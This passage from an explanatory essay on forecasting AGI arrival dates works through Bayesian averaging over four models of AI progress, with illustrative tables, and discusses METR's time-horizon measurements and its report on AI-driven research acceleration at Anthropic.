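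The limit also depends on money, and AI companies' revenue has been growing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends the leading companies' revenue, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, until it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the size of the world economy, so growth has to slow before then, but even half that pace would pay for several more years of scaling. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies' investment plans were still rising steeply.

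The compute-limited model predicts nearly the same releases as the steady trend until the limit arrives. The first signs of the limit would be flattening investment and longer waits for each larger model. If investment flattened but capability kept growing at its old rate, the model would be wrong.

### A missing ingredient that arrives at random

Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found few of them. As evidence that today's AI lacks them, he cites its poor performance on truly novel tasks and its need for far more data than a person. He adds that even where an AI knows more than any human expert, it does much less with that knowledge than a person would. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar view held by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who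 argues that language models don't understand how the world works and can't plan.

Abram, who takes the other side in Tsvi's dialogue, replies that companies have already changed their methods twice. Language models first learned only to imitate human text, which limited them to what people write. Training on human ratings raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raised it again. Researchers can also fail and try again as often as they like. They may not need to find every missing idea themselves if AI becomes good enough at research to find the rest, which leads back to the feedback model.

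If the ingredient does have to come from a breakthrough, the forecaster needs a way to assign probabilities to when it will happen. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success.

The oldest answer to such a problem is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), as if one success and one failure had come before the first trial. Applied to AI, the rule would have told the people at Dartmouth to expect AGI within a year with probability 50%, and within ten years with probability 91%. Davidson keeps the imaginary record but makes it more sensible. He chooses a first-trial probability, 1/N, and a number of "virtual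 successes", v, which amounts to starting with v successes in vN attempts. After n real failures the record shows v successes in vN + n attempts, so the chance for the next year is:

v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number of virtual successes controls how fast the forecaster learns from failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the yearly chance of success starts at 1/100. After 100 years of failure, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts is a longer record than one in 100, so 100 more failures change it less.

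Davidson prefers one virtual success. He chooses N by looking at how long comparable projects took, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and settles on a range from 100 to 1,000, with a central value of 300. At that value, about 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The drop is small because a forecaster who started at 1/300 expected most of those failures. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against getting it soon, and that anyone with a very low estimate must have thought AGI extremely hard before research began.

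He also varies what counts as a trial. Counting years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting growth in researcher-years gives 8%, and counting growth in computing power gives 15%. The last two are higher because the numbers of researchers and chips have multiplied. He then mixes these rules, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and reweights them by the probability each gave to AGI not having arrived yet. If one rule had given a 50% chance to no AGI by 2020 and another 25%, equal weights would become two-thirds and one-third. The mixture gives 8% by 2036, and other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18%.

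Davidson's method deliberately ignores how AI works, so the invented forecaster has to adapt it. Counting years with N at 300, starting from the end of 2026, gives about 1% by the end of 2030 and just under 4% by 2040. The forecaster raises these to 5% and 25% because far more people and chips are devoted to the search now than in an average year since 1956, and because the search is for what language models lack, which may be less than everything AGI needs. The probability starts lower because someone has to find the idea and then build a working system around it. Tsvi's version needs several ideas. Davidson also tested models with several steps, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

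The yearly trials assign probabilities only to dates, so those probabilities would be the same whether or not OpenAI had released GPT-4. To turn the trials into a progress model, the forecaster has to add a claim about what AI can do without the missing ingredient. Tsvi's claim would be that it keeps improving at tasks people have written a lot about but keeps failing at new ones. The missing-ingredient model can therefore assign a high probability to impressive releases over the next two years and a small probability to a breakthrough.

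A model of progress that says AI lacks some ingredient needs to specify what AI cannot do without it, because recent results already count against some versions of the claim. Abram had found that language models' proofs of new theorems usually hid a basic error. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) has since published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the other results could contain errors. A forecaster who had said that AI without the ingredient could not prove anything new should give that model of progress less weight, while one who had said that it could not originate new concepts has more room to dispute what the proofs show.

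### When benchmarks run ahead of real work

Some people expect test scores to rise fast while AI changes ordinary work slowly. Cotra and Narayanan discuss the main reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, where data is slow to collect and mistakes are expensive. A reader can catch errors in a research report that AI writes, but there is no such check when AI spends money on its user's behalf. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make AI reliable enough. He would change his mind if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if AI companies were letting AI make major decisions across their own business.

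This view does not need a fifth model, since each of the four can come with slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues likewise put economic sceptics in a separate group, because someone can expect AGI soon and still expect it to spread slowly. Electricity spread slowly in American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The lag matters most when the milestone requires AI to be doing jobs. The example counts what AI can do in an evaluator's test, so the lag affects it only if Narayanan is right that AI can't learn the work without doing it. A forecaster who believes that should move the dates later under all four models.

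### What three forecasters expected in 2023

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years, for reasons that correspond roughly to these models. Kokotajlo relied on feedback. Cotra agreed with much of his story but expected more delays, and put most of her probability on the years after cheap scaling ends. Erdil explicitly combined two models. He gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model captures most of what matters, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it doesn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait.

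A mixture like this can have a median that differs from the median of either half. Suppose the compute-based model gives an 80% chance of arrival within 40 years and the other half gives a 20% chance. Weighted equally, they give a 50% chance, so the median of the mixture is 40 years. Erdil's long median is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of arrival much sooner.

Their near-term expectations differed less than their dates. In Erdil's median world, AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years and handle harder coding tasks without mistakes. Within ten years, individual AI companies would earn about $30 billion a year, in an industry as valuable as today's technology companies but no more transformative. None of the three was counting on AI being able, within a few years, to learn unfamiliar skills as flexibly as people do. Kokotajlo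 and Cotra thought AI could automate AI research without this ability, by training directly on research and coding. Erdil thought AI that lacked it would have strange gaps that kept it from replacing engineers.

Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario in six stages, and each of them gave a probability of AGI by 2027 at every stage, supposing that events had followed the scenario so far:

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
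|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger, better model than GPT-4 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular agent that works on its own in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some new games well at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: an agent that keeps learning and doubles researchers' output | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI that does nearly all its company's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
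| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo, who expected AGI in 2027, and Erdil, who expected it in the 2060s, were the two people furthest apart. Both said that a better model in early 2024 would not change their minds at all, because they already expected one. Cotra's answer implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for AGI by 2027 against later. The answers differ greatly at the fifth stage, where the odds roughly double for Kokotajlo and Cotra and rise about 44-fold for Erdil. Erdil explained that an AI doing all the work of a research company would practically be AGI already, and that he would update far less if it had automated only the research.

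By early 2025, events had moved faster than in Erdil's median scenario. OpenAI's revenue was $4 billion in 2024, and a commenter on the dialogue pointed out that if it tripled each year, it would reach $30 billion around 2026. In August 2026 the Business Times reported that the company's revenue run rate had passed that figure (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30, but no further, because the abilities his dates depended on, staying coherent through long tasks and acting independently, had improved only at about the rate he expected.

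Cotra shortened her timelines substantially because AI agents had improved on tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had predicted. She had also expected an agent that could book her flights by then, but there wasn't one she would use, and she took this as at least some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo disagreed about how strong that evidence was, because he had expected useful assistants to appear only a year or two before superintelligence. He kept his median at 2027.

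### Deriving the weights

The invented forecaster now needs a prior for each model, P(M), which is the probability that the model describes how AI will develop. The forecaster also needs the probability, under each model, that the milestone arrives in each period. All the figures are illustrative.

| Model | Prior | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
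| Steady trend | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Compute-limited | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Missing ingredient | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The probability that the feedback model is right and the milestone arrives by 2030 is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The corresponding products for the other three models are 0.0875, 0.02 and 0.01. These four products sum to 0.2775, the forecaster's probability for the short hypothesis. The long hypothesis gets 0.01 + 0.0875 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3975, and the middle one gets the remaining 0.325.

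A weight is a model's share of its hypothesis's total. Feedback accounts for 0.16 of the 0.2775, so its weight under the short hypothesis is 0.577. In general:

P(M|H) = P(H|M) × P(M) / P(H)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the arrival date as the observation.

| Model | Weight under the short hypothesis | Weight under the long hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.577 | 0.025 |
| Steady trend | 0.315 | 0.220 |
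| Compute-limited | 0.072 | 0.377 |
| Missing ingredient | 0.036 | 0.377 |

Both hypotheses contain all four models, although people often argue as if "AGI by 2030" meant the feedback story and "AGI after 2040" meant that language models had hit a wall. Feedback makes up less than 60% of the short hypothesis. The rest includes futures in which companies kept to the trend and a few in which someone found the missing ingredient in 2028. In almost a quarter of the long hypothesis, progress stayed steady but the milestone was further away than it looked. In a small part of it, AI sped up research but new ideas grew harder to find just as quickly.

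The steady trend gives the same probability, 0.25, to both the short and long periods, but it has more weight under the short hypothesis. Multiplying 0.25 by its prior of 0.35 gives a contribution of 0.0875 in both cases, which is a larger share of the short hypothesis's smaller total. Because the steady trend favours the 2030s, its weight is below its prior under both of these hypotheses, but it is 0.54 under the middle hypothesis.

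A forecaster who estimates the weights directly, by asking "if AGI comes by 2030, why did it?", can easily contradict their other beliefs. If they multiply feedback's weight under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability and add the results, the total must equal feedback's prior of 0.20. Someone who accepts these weights and these probabilities for the three hypotheses, but also thinks feedback is more likely than not, is being inconsistent.

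For the same reason, the forecaster can't change one weight on its own. Suppose the forecaster gave feedback only a 0.40 chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 and moved the difference to the 2030s. The weight on feedback under the short hypothesis would fall from 0.577 to 0.405, and the probability of the short hypothesis would fall from about 28% to 20%.

Large simulations show the same relationship. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, 17% of all runs had feedback at least as strong as the group's earlier forecast assumed, compared with 35% of the runs that reached the group's earlier coding milestone in 2027. The share was higher in the early runs partly because strong feedback helps cause early arrival, and partly because the forecasters assumed that settings which speed up coding tend to come with settings which speed up research taste.

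The forecaster also has to use the priors they held, or would have held, just before the release being judged. If they raised the prior of the steady trend because GPT-4 arrived on schedule, using that raised prior to judge GPT-4 would count the release twice.

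## Getting a probability for a release from each model

The weights set how much each model counts within a hypothesis. The formula also requires the probability of the release under each model. To get that probability, the forecaster first has to describe the release precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it happened.

### Describing the release in advance

"A company will release an impressive new model next year" is almost certain under all four models, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. That is why neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil expected to change his mind if a better model than GPT-4 appeared. A description can also be too detailed. No model of progress can give a probability that a company releases a system with a particular name on a particular Tuesday. Such details are about equally improbable under every model, so they cancel when the forecaster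 divides one likelihood by another. The description needs only the features whose probabilities differ between the models.

A measured quantity usually works best, such as the growth of the leading AI's time horizon over a year. The forecaster divides its possible values into bands that don't overlap and together cover every result. Each model then assigns a probability to each band, and these probabilities add up to one. Cotra (2026) describes such a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the best AI had a horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate. Cotra expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours, a 20% chance of more than 40, and therefore a 60% chance of a value in between.

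The forecaster has to fix the bands before seeing the result. Suppose two models give these made-up probabilities to a year's growth in the time horizon:

| Growth in a year | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5-fold | 13% | 84% |
| 5- to 7-fold | 24% | 12% |
| More than 7-fold | 63% | 4% |

The horizon then grows 6-fold. With these bands, the result is twice as probable under the fast model as under the slow one. But a supporter of the fast model could describe it as "more than 5-fold growth", which has a probability of 87% under the fast model and 16% under the slow one, a ratio of 5.4. A supporter of the slow model could describe it as "less than 7-fold growth" and get a ratio of 2.6 in favour of the slow model. Both descriptions are true, but each merges the band that contains the result with a neighbouring band that favours its author's model, which nobody can do without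 knowing the result.

### What a time horizon can and cannot measure

METR estimates an AI's time horizon using how long people take on the tasks it gives the AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer's progress could therefore appear to speed up while its AIs' horizons are growing towards 30 minutes and slow down afterwards, even if the underlying pace stays the same.

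The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

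It is therefore safer to define bands by growth than by a level such as "20 hours". An error that doubles both this year's reading and last year's doesn't change the ratio between them. But the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Random error is a bigger problem for the newest systems. Cotra reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The interval covers all of Cotra's middle band, 15 to 40 hours, and extends into the bands on either side, so a single estimate like this is not enough to tell which of her three bands the AI belongs in.

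METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve exponentially on some tasks whose results a computer can check. A forecaster who measured coding and one who measured research judgment could therefore reach different conclusions about the same AI.

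Records of actual work differ even more from the benchmarks. Using data that OpenAI and Google published, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. But workplace data have their own bias. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If researchers hand over harder tasks each month, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents'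 ability.

No single measure is right for every purpose, but the forecaster has to choose one before the release, because someone who waits can find a measure to support either hypothesis.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The feedback model differs from the others mainly in its forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of that speed-up at Anthropic. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and used staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express'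 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

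The result also depended on how METR analysed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure, either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

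METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of its current size. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Naam argues that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Training compute is only one input, so METR could be right about it and the economists right about the others, but AI would then account for less than METR's 80%.

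In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

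Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

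### The probability of a report

Outsiders did not observe progress at Anthropic doubling. They observed METR reporting that it had, which could have happened even if progress had sped up much less. The likelihood under each model of progress therefore has to cover both possibilities:

P(report | model) = P(doubling | model) × P(report | doubling) + P(no doubling | model) × P(report | no doubling)

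As an invented example, suppose METR would report a doubling with probability 0.6 if one had happened and 0.1 if it hadn't. Suppose the feedback model gives a 40% chance of a doubling by October 2026, and the steady trend gives 5%. The probability of a report is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 under feedback and 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125 under the steady trend, a ratio of 2.4 in favour of feedback. Treating the reported doubling as certain would give a ratio of 8. The ratio from a report could not exceed 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, even if feedback guaranteed a doubling and the steady trend ruled it out.

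The result depends heavily on the 0.1 chance of a false report. Raising it to 0.2 lowers the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.6. There are several reasons to think a false report was fairly likely. According to Infobae, METR itself is concerned that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's staff also disagreed to some extent, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to find a mistake, though they don't make METR more likely to have made one.

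However, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Wishful reading is therefore a poor explanation. METR had also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR said that the company's August report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It said this while agreeing, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

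Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already estimated the acceleration at 1.7, but it used the same index and much of the same data as METR's estimate. If the index exaggerates the gains, both estimates are too high. A forecaster who counted them as independent confirmations would overstate the evidence.

The August report shows how wording can hide a result. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. A band edge at exactly 2 would put 1.97 in the same band as 1.1. Before choosing band edges, a forecaster should ask which values the person reporting the result would have a reason to stay below.

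Reports also lag behind capabilities. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. A release's description should therefore specify whether internal systems count. If they do, the forecaster must also estimate how likely outsiders are to hear about them.

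### A trend with scatter

A forecaster can calculate the likelihood directly for a model that extrapolates a trend. The steady trend has versions with different doubling times. A doubling time of seven months means 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 3.3. A doubling time of four months means three doublings a year, which multiplies it by 8.

*METR Time Horizons* explains that METR's early estimate of faster growth, with time horizons doubling every three to five months from 2024, rested on only six data points. Other evidence now supports the faster rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the Epoch index corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, close to the three that a four-month doubling time implies.

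Actual growth will not land exactly on either line, so the forecaster needs to say how far from it results usually fall. Suppose results follow a bell curve around the line, with a standard deviation, called the scatter here, of 0.6 doublings. About two-thirds of results would then be within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction. The probability of a result near a given point is proportional to the height of the curve there, which is

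exp(−z²/2)

where z is the distance from the line divided by the scatter.

If the horizon grows 5-fold, that is 2.32 doublings. The four-month line predicted 3, so the result is 0.68 doublings away, or 1.13 times the scatter, where the curve's height is 0.53. The seven-month line predicted 1.71, so the result is 1.01 times the scatter away, where the height is 0.60. The ratio of the four-month height to the seven-month height is about 0.9, which is practically no evidence either way. If the horizon instead grows 8-fold, the result exactly matches the four-month prediction, where the height is 1, and is 2.14 times the scatter from the seven-month prediction, where the height is 0.10. This result favours four months by about 9.9 to 1.

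The scatter has to include measurement error, which is large for the newest systems. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 3.6 doublings. If it were a 95% interval on a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 doublings. This is rough, because the real interval is lopsided. If the measurement error is independent of the other scatter of 0.6 doublings, the total scatter would be the square root of 0.6² + 0.9², or about 1.1 doublings. The table shows how much that changes the ratio between the four-month and seven-month models.

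| Growth in a year | Ratio with scatter 0.6 | Ratio with scatter 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 5-fold | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 8-fold | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | about 1,100 | about 8 |

Setting the scatter too low is the easiest way to make weak evidence look strong. The past spread of results around the trend line is a starting value for the scatter, which has to increase with any uncertainty about the line itself. For comparison, the factor of 2.7 between the 20th and 80th percentiles of Cotra's forecast implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, although in January she was predicting less than a year ahead.

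The ratio of 1,100 in the last row needs particular caution because it comes from the far edge of the seven-month curve, where the bell shape gives large surprises almost no probability. Real trends sometimes break, so a forecaster should add a small chance of a sudden change to both models to keep one extreme reading from settling the question.

### Counting simulated runs

For the feedback model, which has no simple line to extrapolate, the AI Futures Project runs its computer model many times, drawing random values for the uncertain settings on each run. The share of runs that match an observation is the model's likelihood for it. For example, if 300 of 10,000 runs match, the likelihood is 3%.

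Lifland and colleagues used this method to show how much METR's report had surprised them. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Lifland's group worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, which favoured fast progress most, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

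"At least 1.7" describes a different observation from "about 1.7". Suppose someone runs a version of the model with weak feedback and a version with strong feedback 1,000 times each, with these invented results:

| Speed-up in the run | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1.7 | 30 runs | 50 runs |
| 1.7 to 1.8 | 20 runs | 50 runs |
| More than 1.8 | 20 runs | 500 runs |

The rest of the runs have speed-ups below 1.6. A speed-up of at least 1.7 occurs in 40 runs with weak feedback and 550 with strong feedback, a ratio of almost 14. A speed-up of about 1.7 (between 1.6 and 1.8) occurs in 50 and 100 runs, a ratio of 2. The first ratio is higher because it includes 500 strong-feedback runs with speed-ups above 1.8. In many of them, research might be going 3 or 10 times as fast by now, which did not happen, so these 500 runs should not count towards the probability of the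 result.

METR gave a central estimate and a range, not just a lower limit, so "about 1.7" describes what outsiders learned better than "at least 1.7". The best calculation would weight each run by the probability that METR would have published this estimate if the speed-up in that run were real. A run with a speed-up of 1.3 would then get some weight, because METR considered a figure near 1.3 possible, and a run with a speed-up of 10 would get almost none.

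The 4% is not by itself evidence against the feedback model, because rival models may have given the same observation even less. Someone who expected AI to contribute almost nothing to research by late 2026 would have given a 1.7-fold speed-up a probability well under 4%. METR's report therefore favors the feedback model over that view, even though it surprised the people who built the feedback model.

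Counting runs becomes unreliable when few of them match. With 10 matches, chance can easily change the count by a third. With no matches in 1,000 runs, the model's true probability might still be as high as 0.3%, so the forecaster should run more simulations or widen the band before calling the result impossible. But more runs cannot correct a mistake in the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a mistake in their model after the surprise.

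### Asking people who hold each view

When a view has no equations, a forecaster can ask people who hold it for probabilities before the result is known. The forecaster then doesn't have to imagine the world as an opponent sees it, and supporters can't claim afterwards that their view had predicted the result. For example, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. From that range we can tell which direction METR's finding should move someone who shares his view, but not how far, because a range without percentages gives no probability for results outside it. Cotra's percentiles are more useful because they cover the whole range of outcomes.

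People's forecasts usually average over several models of progress. Suppose a forecaster gives the feedback model a 50% chance of being right and an above-trend release a 30% chance. She might put the chance of that release at 50% under feedback and 10% otherwise, or at 40% and 20%. Both pairs average to 30%, but the first gives a likelihood ratio of 5 and the second a ratio of 2. Forecasters therefore have to ask a conditional question, such as "If AI is already speeding up AI research, how likely is an above-trend release this year?"

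The Forecasting Research Institute tried a structured version of this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration in which people on opposite sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

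The collaboration was about catastrophe, so its probabilities cannot serve as likelihoods for arrival dates. People may find it easier to agree on what would change their minds about dates, because dates depend more directly on how fast AI is improving now. But the study shows that people can disagree enormously about the distant future while hardly disagreeing about the next few years. If both sides give similar probabilities to every band, the release will be weak evidence, and a forecaster who sees no difference shouldn't keep adjusting the bands to create one.

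### The invented forecaster's probabilities

The invented forecaster will judge the best AI released over the next year by how many times longer its time horizon is than that of the best AI at the start. METR must measure both on the same set of tasks, and the new AI must be available to the public. For the steady trend, the forecaster uses a four-month doubling time and a scatter of 0.6 doublings. A release is on trend if growth is between 5.2-fold and 12.3-fold, above trend if growth is larger, and below trend if it is smaller. All the probabilities are illustrative.

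| Model | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Steady trend | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Compute-limited | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Missing ingredient | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The second row follows from the bell curve, which puts 70% of results between 5.2- and 12.3-fold and 15% on each side. The other rows are judgements, but the forecaster can check them by expressing them as curves. The feedback row corresponds to expected growth of 12.3-fold, or a doubling every 3.3 months, with a larger scatter of 0.97 doublings because nobody knows how strong the feedback is. The last two rows correspond to about 6-fold growth with a scatter of 0.81 doublings, since compute may or may not have run short within the year, and AI may or may not have reached tasks that need the missing ingredient.

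The feedback row has half its probability outside the above-trend band because AI might speed up research without the gains appearing within a year. Someone who put 0.95 in that band would get much stronger evidence for the feedback hypothesis from an above-trend release, but would have to be prepared to almost abandon it if the release was on trend.

Compared with the steady trend, an on-trend release is slightly stronger evidence against feedback than a below-trend release is. The ratios of feedback's probability to the steady trend's are 0.57 for on trend and 0.67 for below trend. The steady trend puts so much probability on an on-trend result that it leaves less for other results, while feedback's wide scatter gives some probability to a below-trend release. A below-trend release is much stronger evidence against feedback when the comparison is with the compute-limited model, where the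 ratio is 0.25.

The table assumes that METR can measure the release. If the new AI solved nearly every task, METR might publish only a lower limit, which is more likely after fast progress than after slow progress. A forecaster who discarded such cases would lose evidence for feedback, so it is better to decide beforehand that a lower limit above 12.3-fold counts as above trend, and to add a fourth band for results that fit none of the other three. The scatter also assumes that METR's longer tasks have reduced the measurement error. With a scatter of 1.1, the steady trend would give an on-trend release a probability of only 43%.

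The last two rows are identical, so no result on this measure can help the forecaster decide between the compute-limited model and the missing-ingredient model. To tell them apart, the forecaster would need a second measure, such as METR's open-ended research tasks. If compute were the limit, scores on those tasks would probably keep rising for as long as companies could afford more of it. If AI lacked an ingredient that the tasks require, extra compute would barely raise them.

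## How averaging over the models moves the ratio

The invented forecaster now has a weight for each model under each hypothesis and a probability for each kind of release under each model. To find the probability of an above-trend release under a hypothesis, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the release's probability under that model, then adds the products. All the figures are still illustrative.

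| Model | Probability of an above-trend release | Weight under short | Product | Weight under long | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.50 | 0.577 | 0.288 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Steady trend | 0.15 | 0.315 | 0.047 | 0.220 | 0.033 |
| Compute-limited | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.377 | 0.038 |
| Missing ingredient | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.377 | 0.038 |
| Total | | | 0.346 | | 0.121 |

The averaged likelihood of the release is 0.346 under the short hypothesis and 0.121 under the long one, so the ratio is about 2.9. (The last column seems to add up to 0.122 because of rounding.)

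The feedback model supplies 83% of the probability that the short hypothesis gives the release. Under the long hypothesis, the model has a weight of 2.5% but supplies a tenth of the probability, because it gives the release five times the probability that the compute-limited and missing-ingredient models each do.

The same steps work for the other two results. For an on-trend release, the short hypothesis's average is 0.577 × 0.40 + 0.315 × 0.70 + 0.072 × 0.50 + 0.036 × 0.50, or 0.505. The last column of the next table shows the ratio from comparing the feedback model alone with the compute-limited model alone.

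| Release | Averaged likelihood, short | Averaged likelihood, long | Ratio | Feedback against compute-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above trend | 0.346 | 0.121 | 2.9 | 5 |
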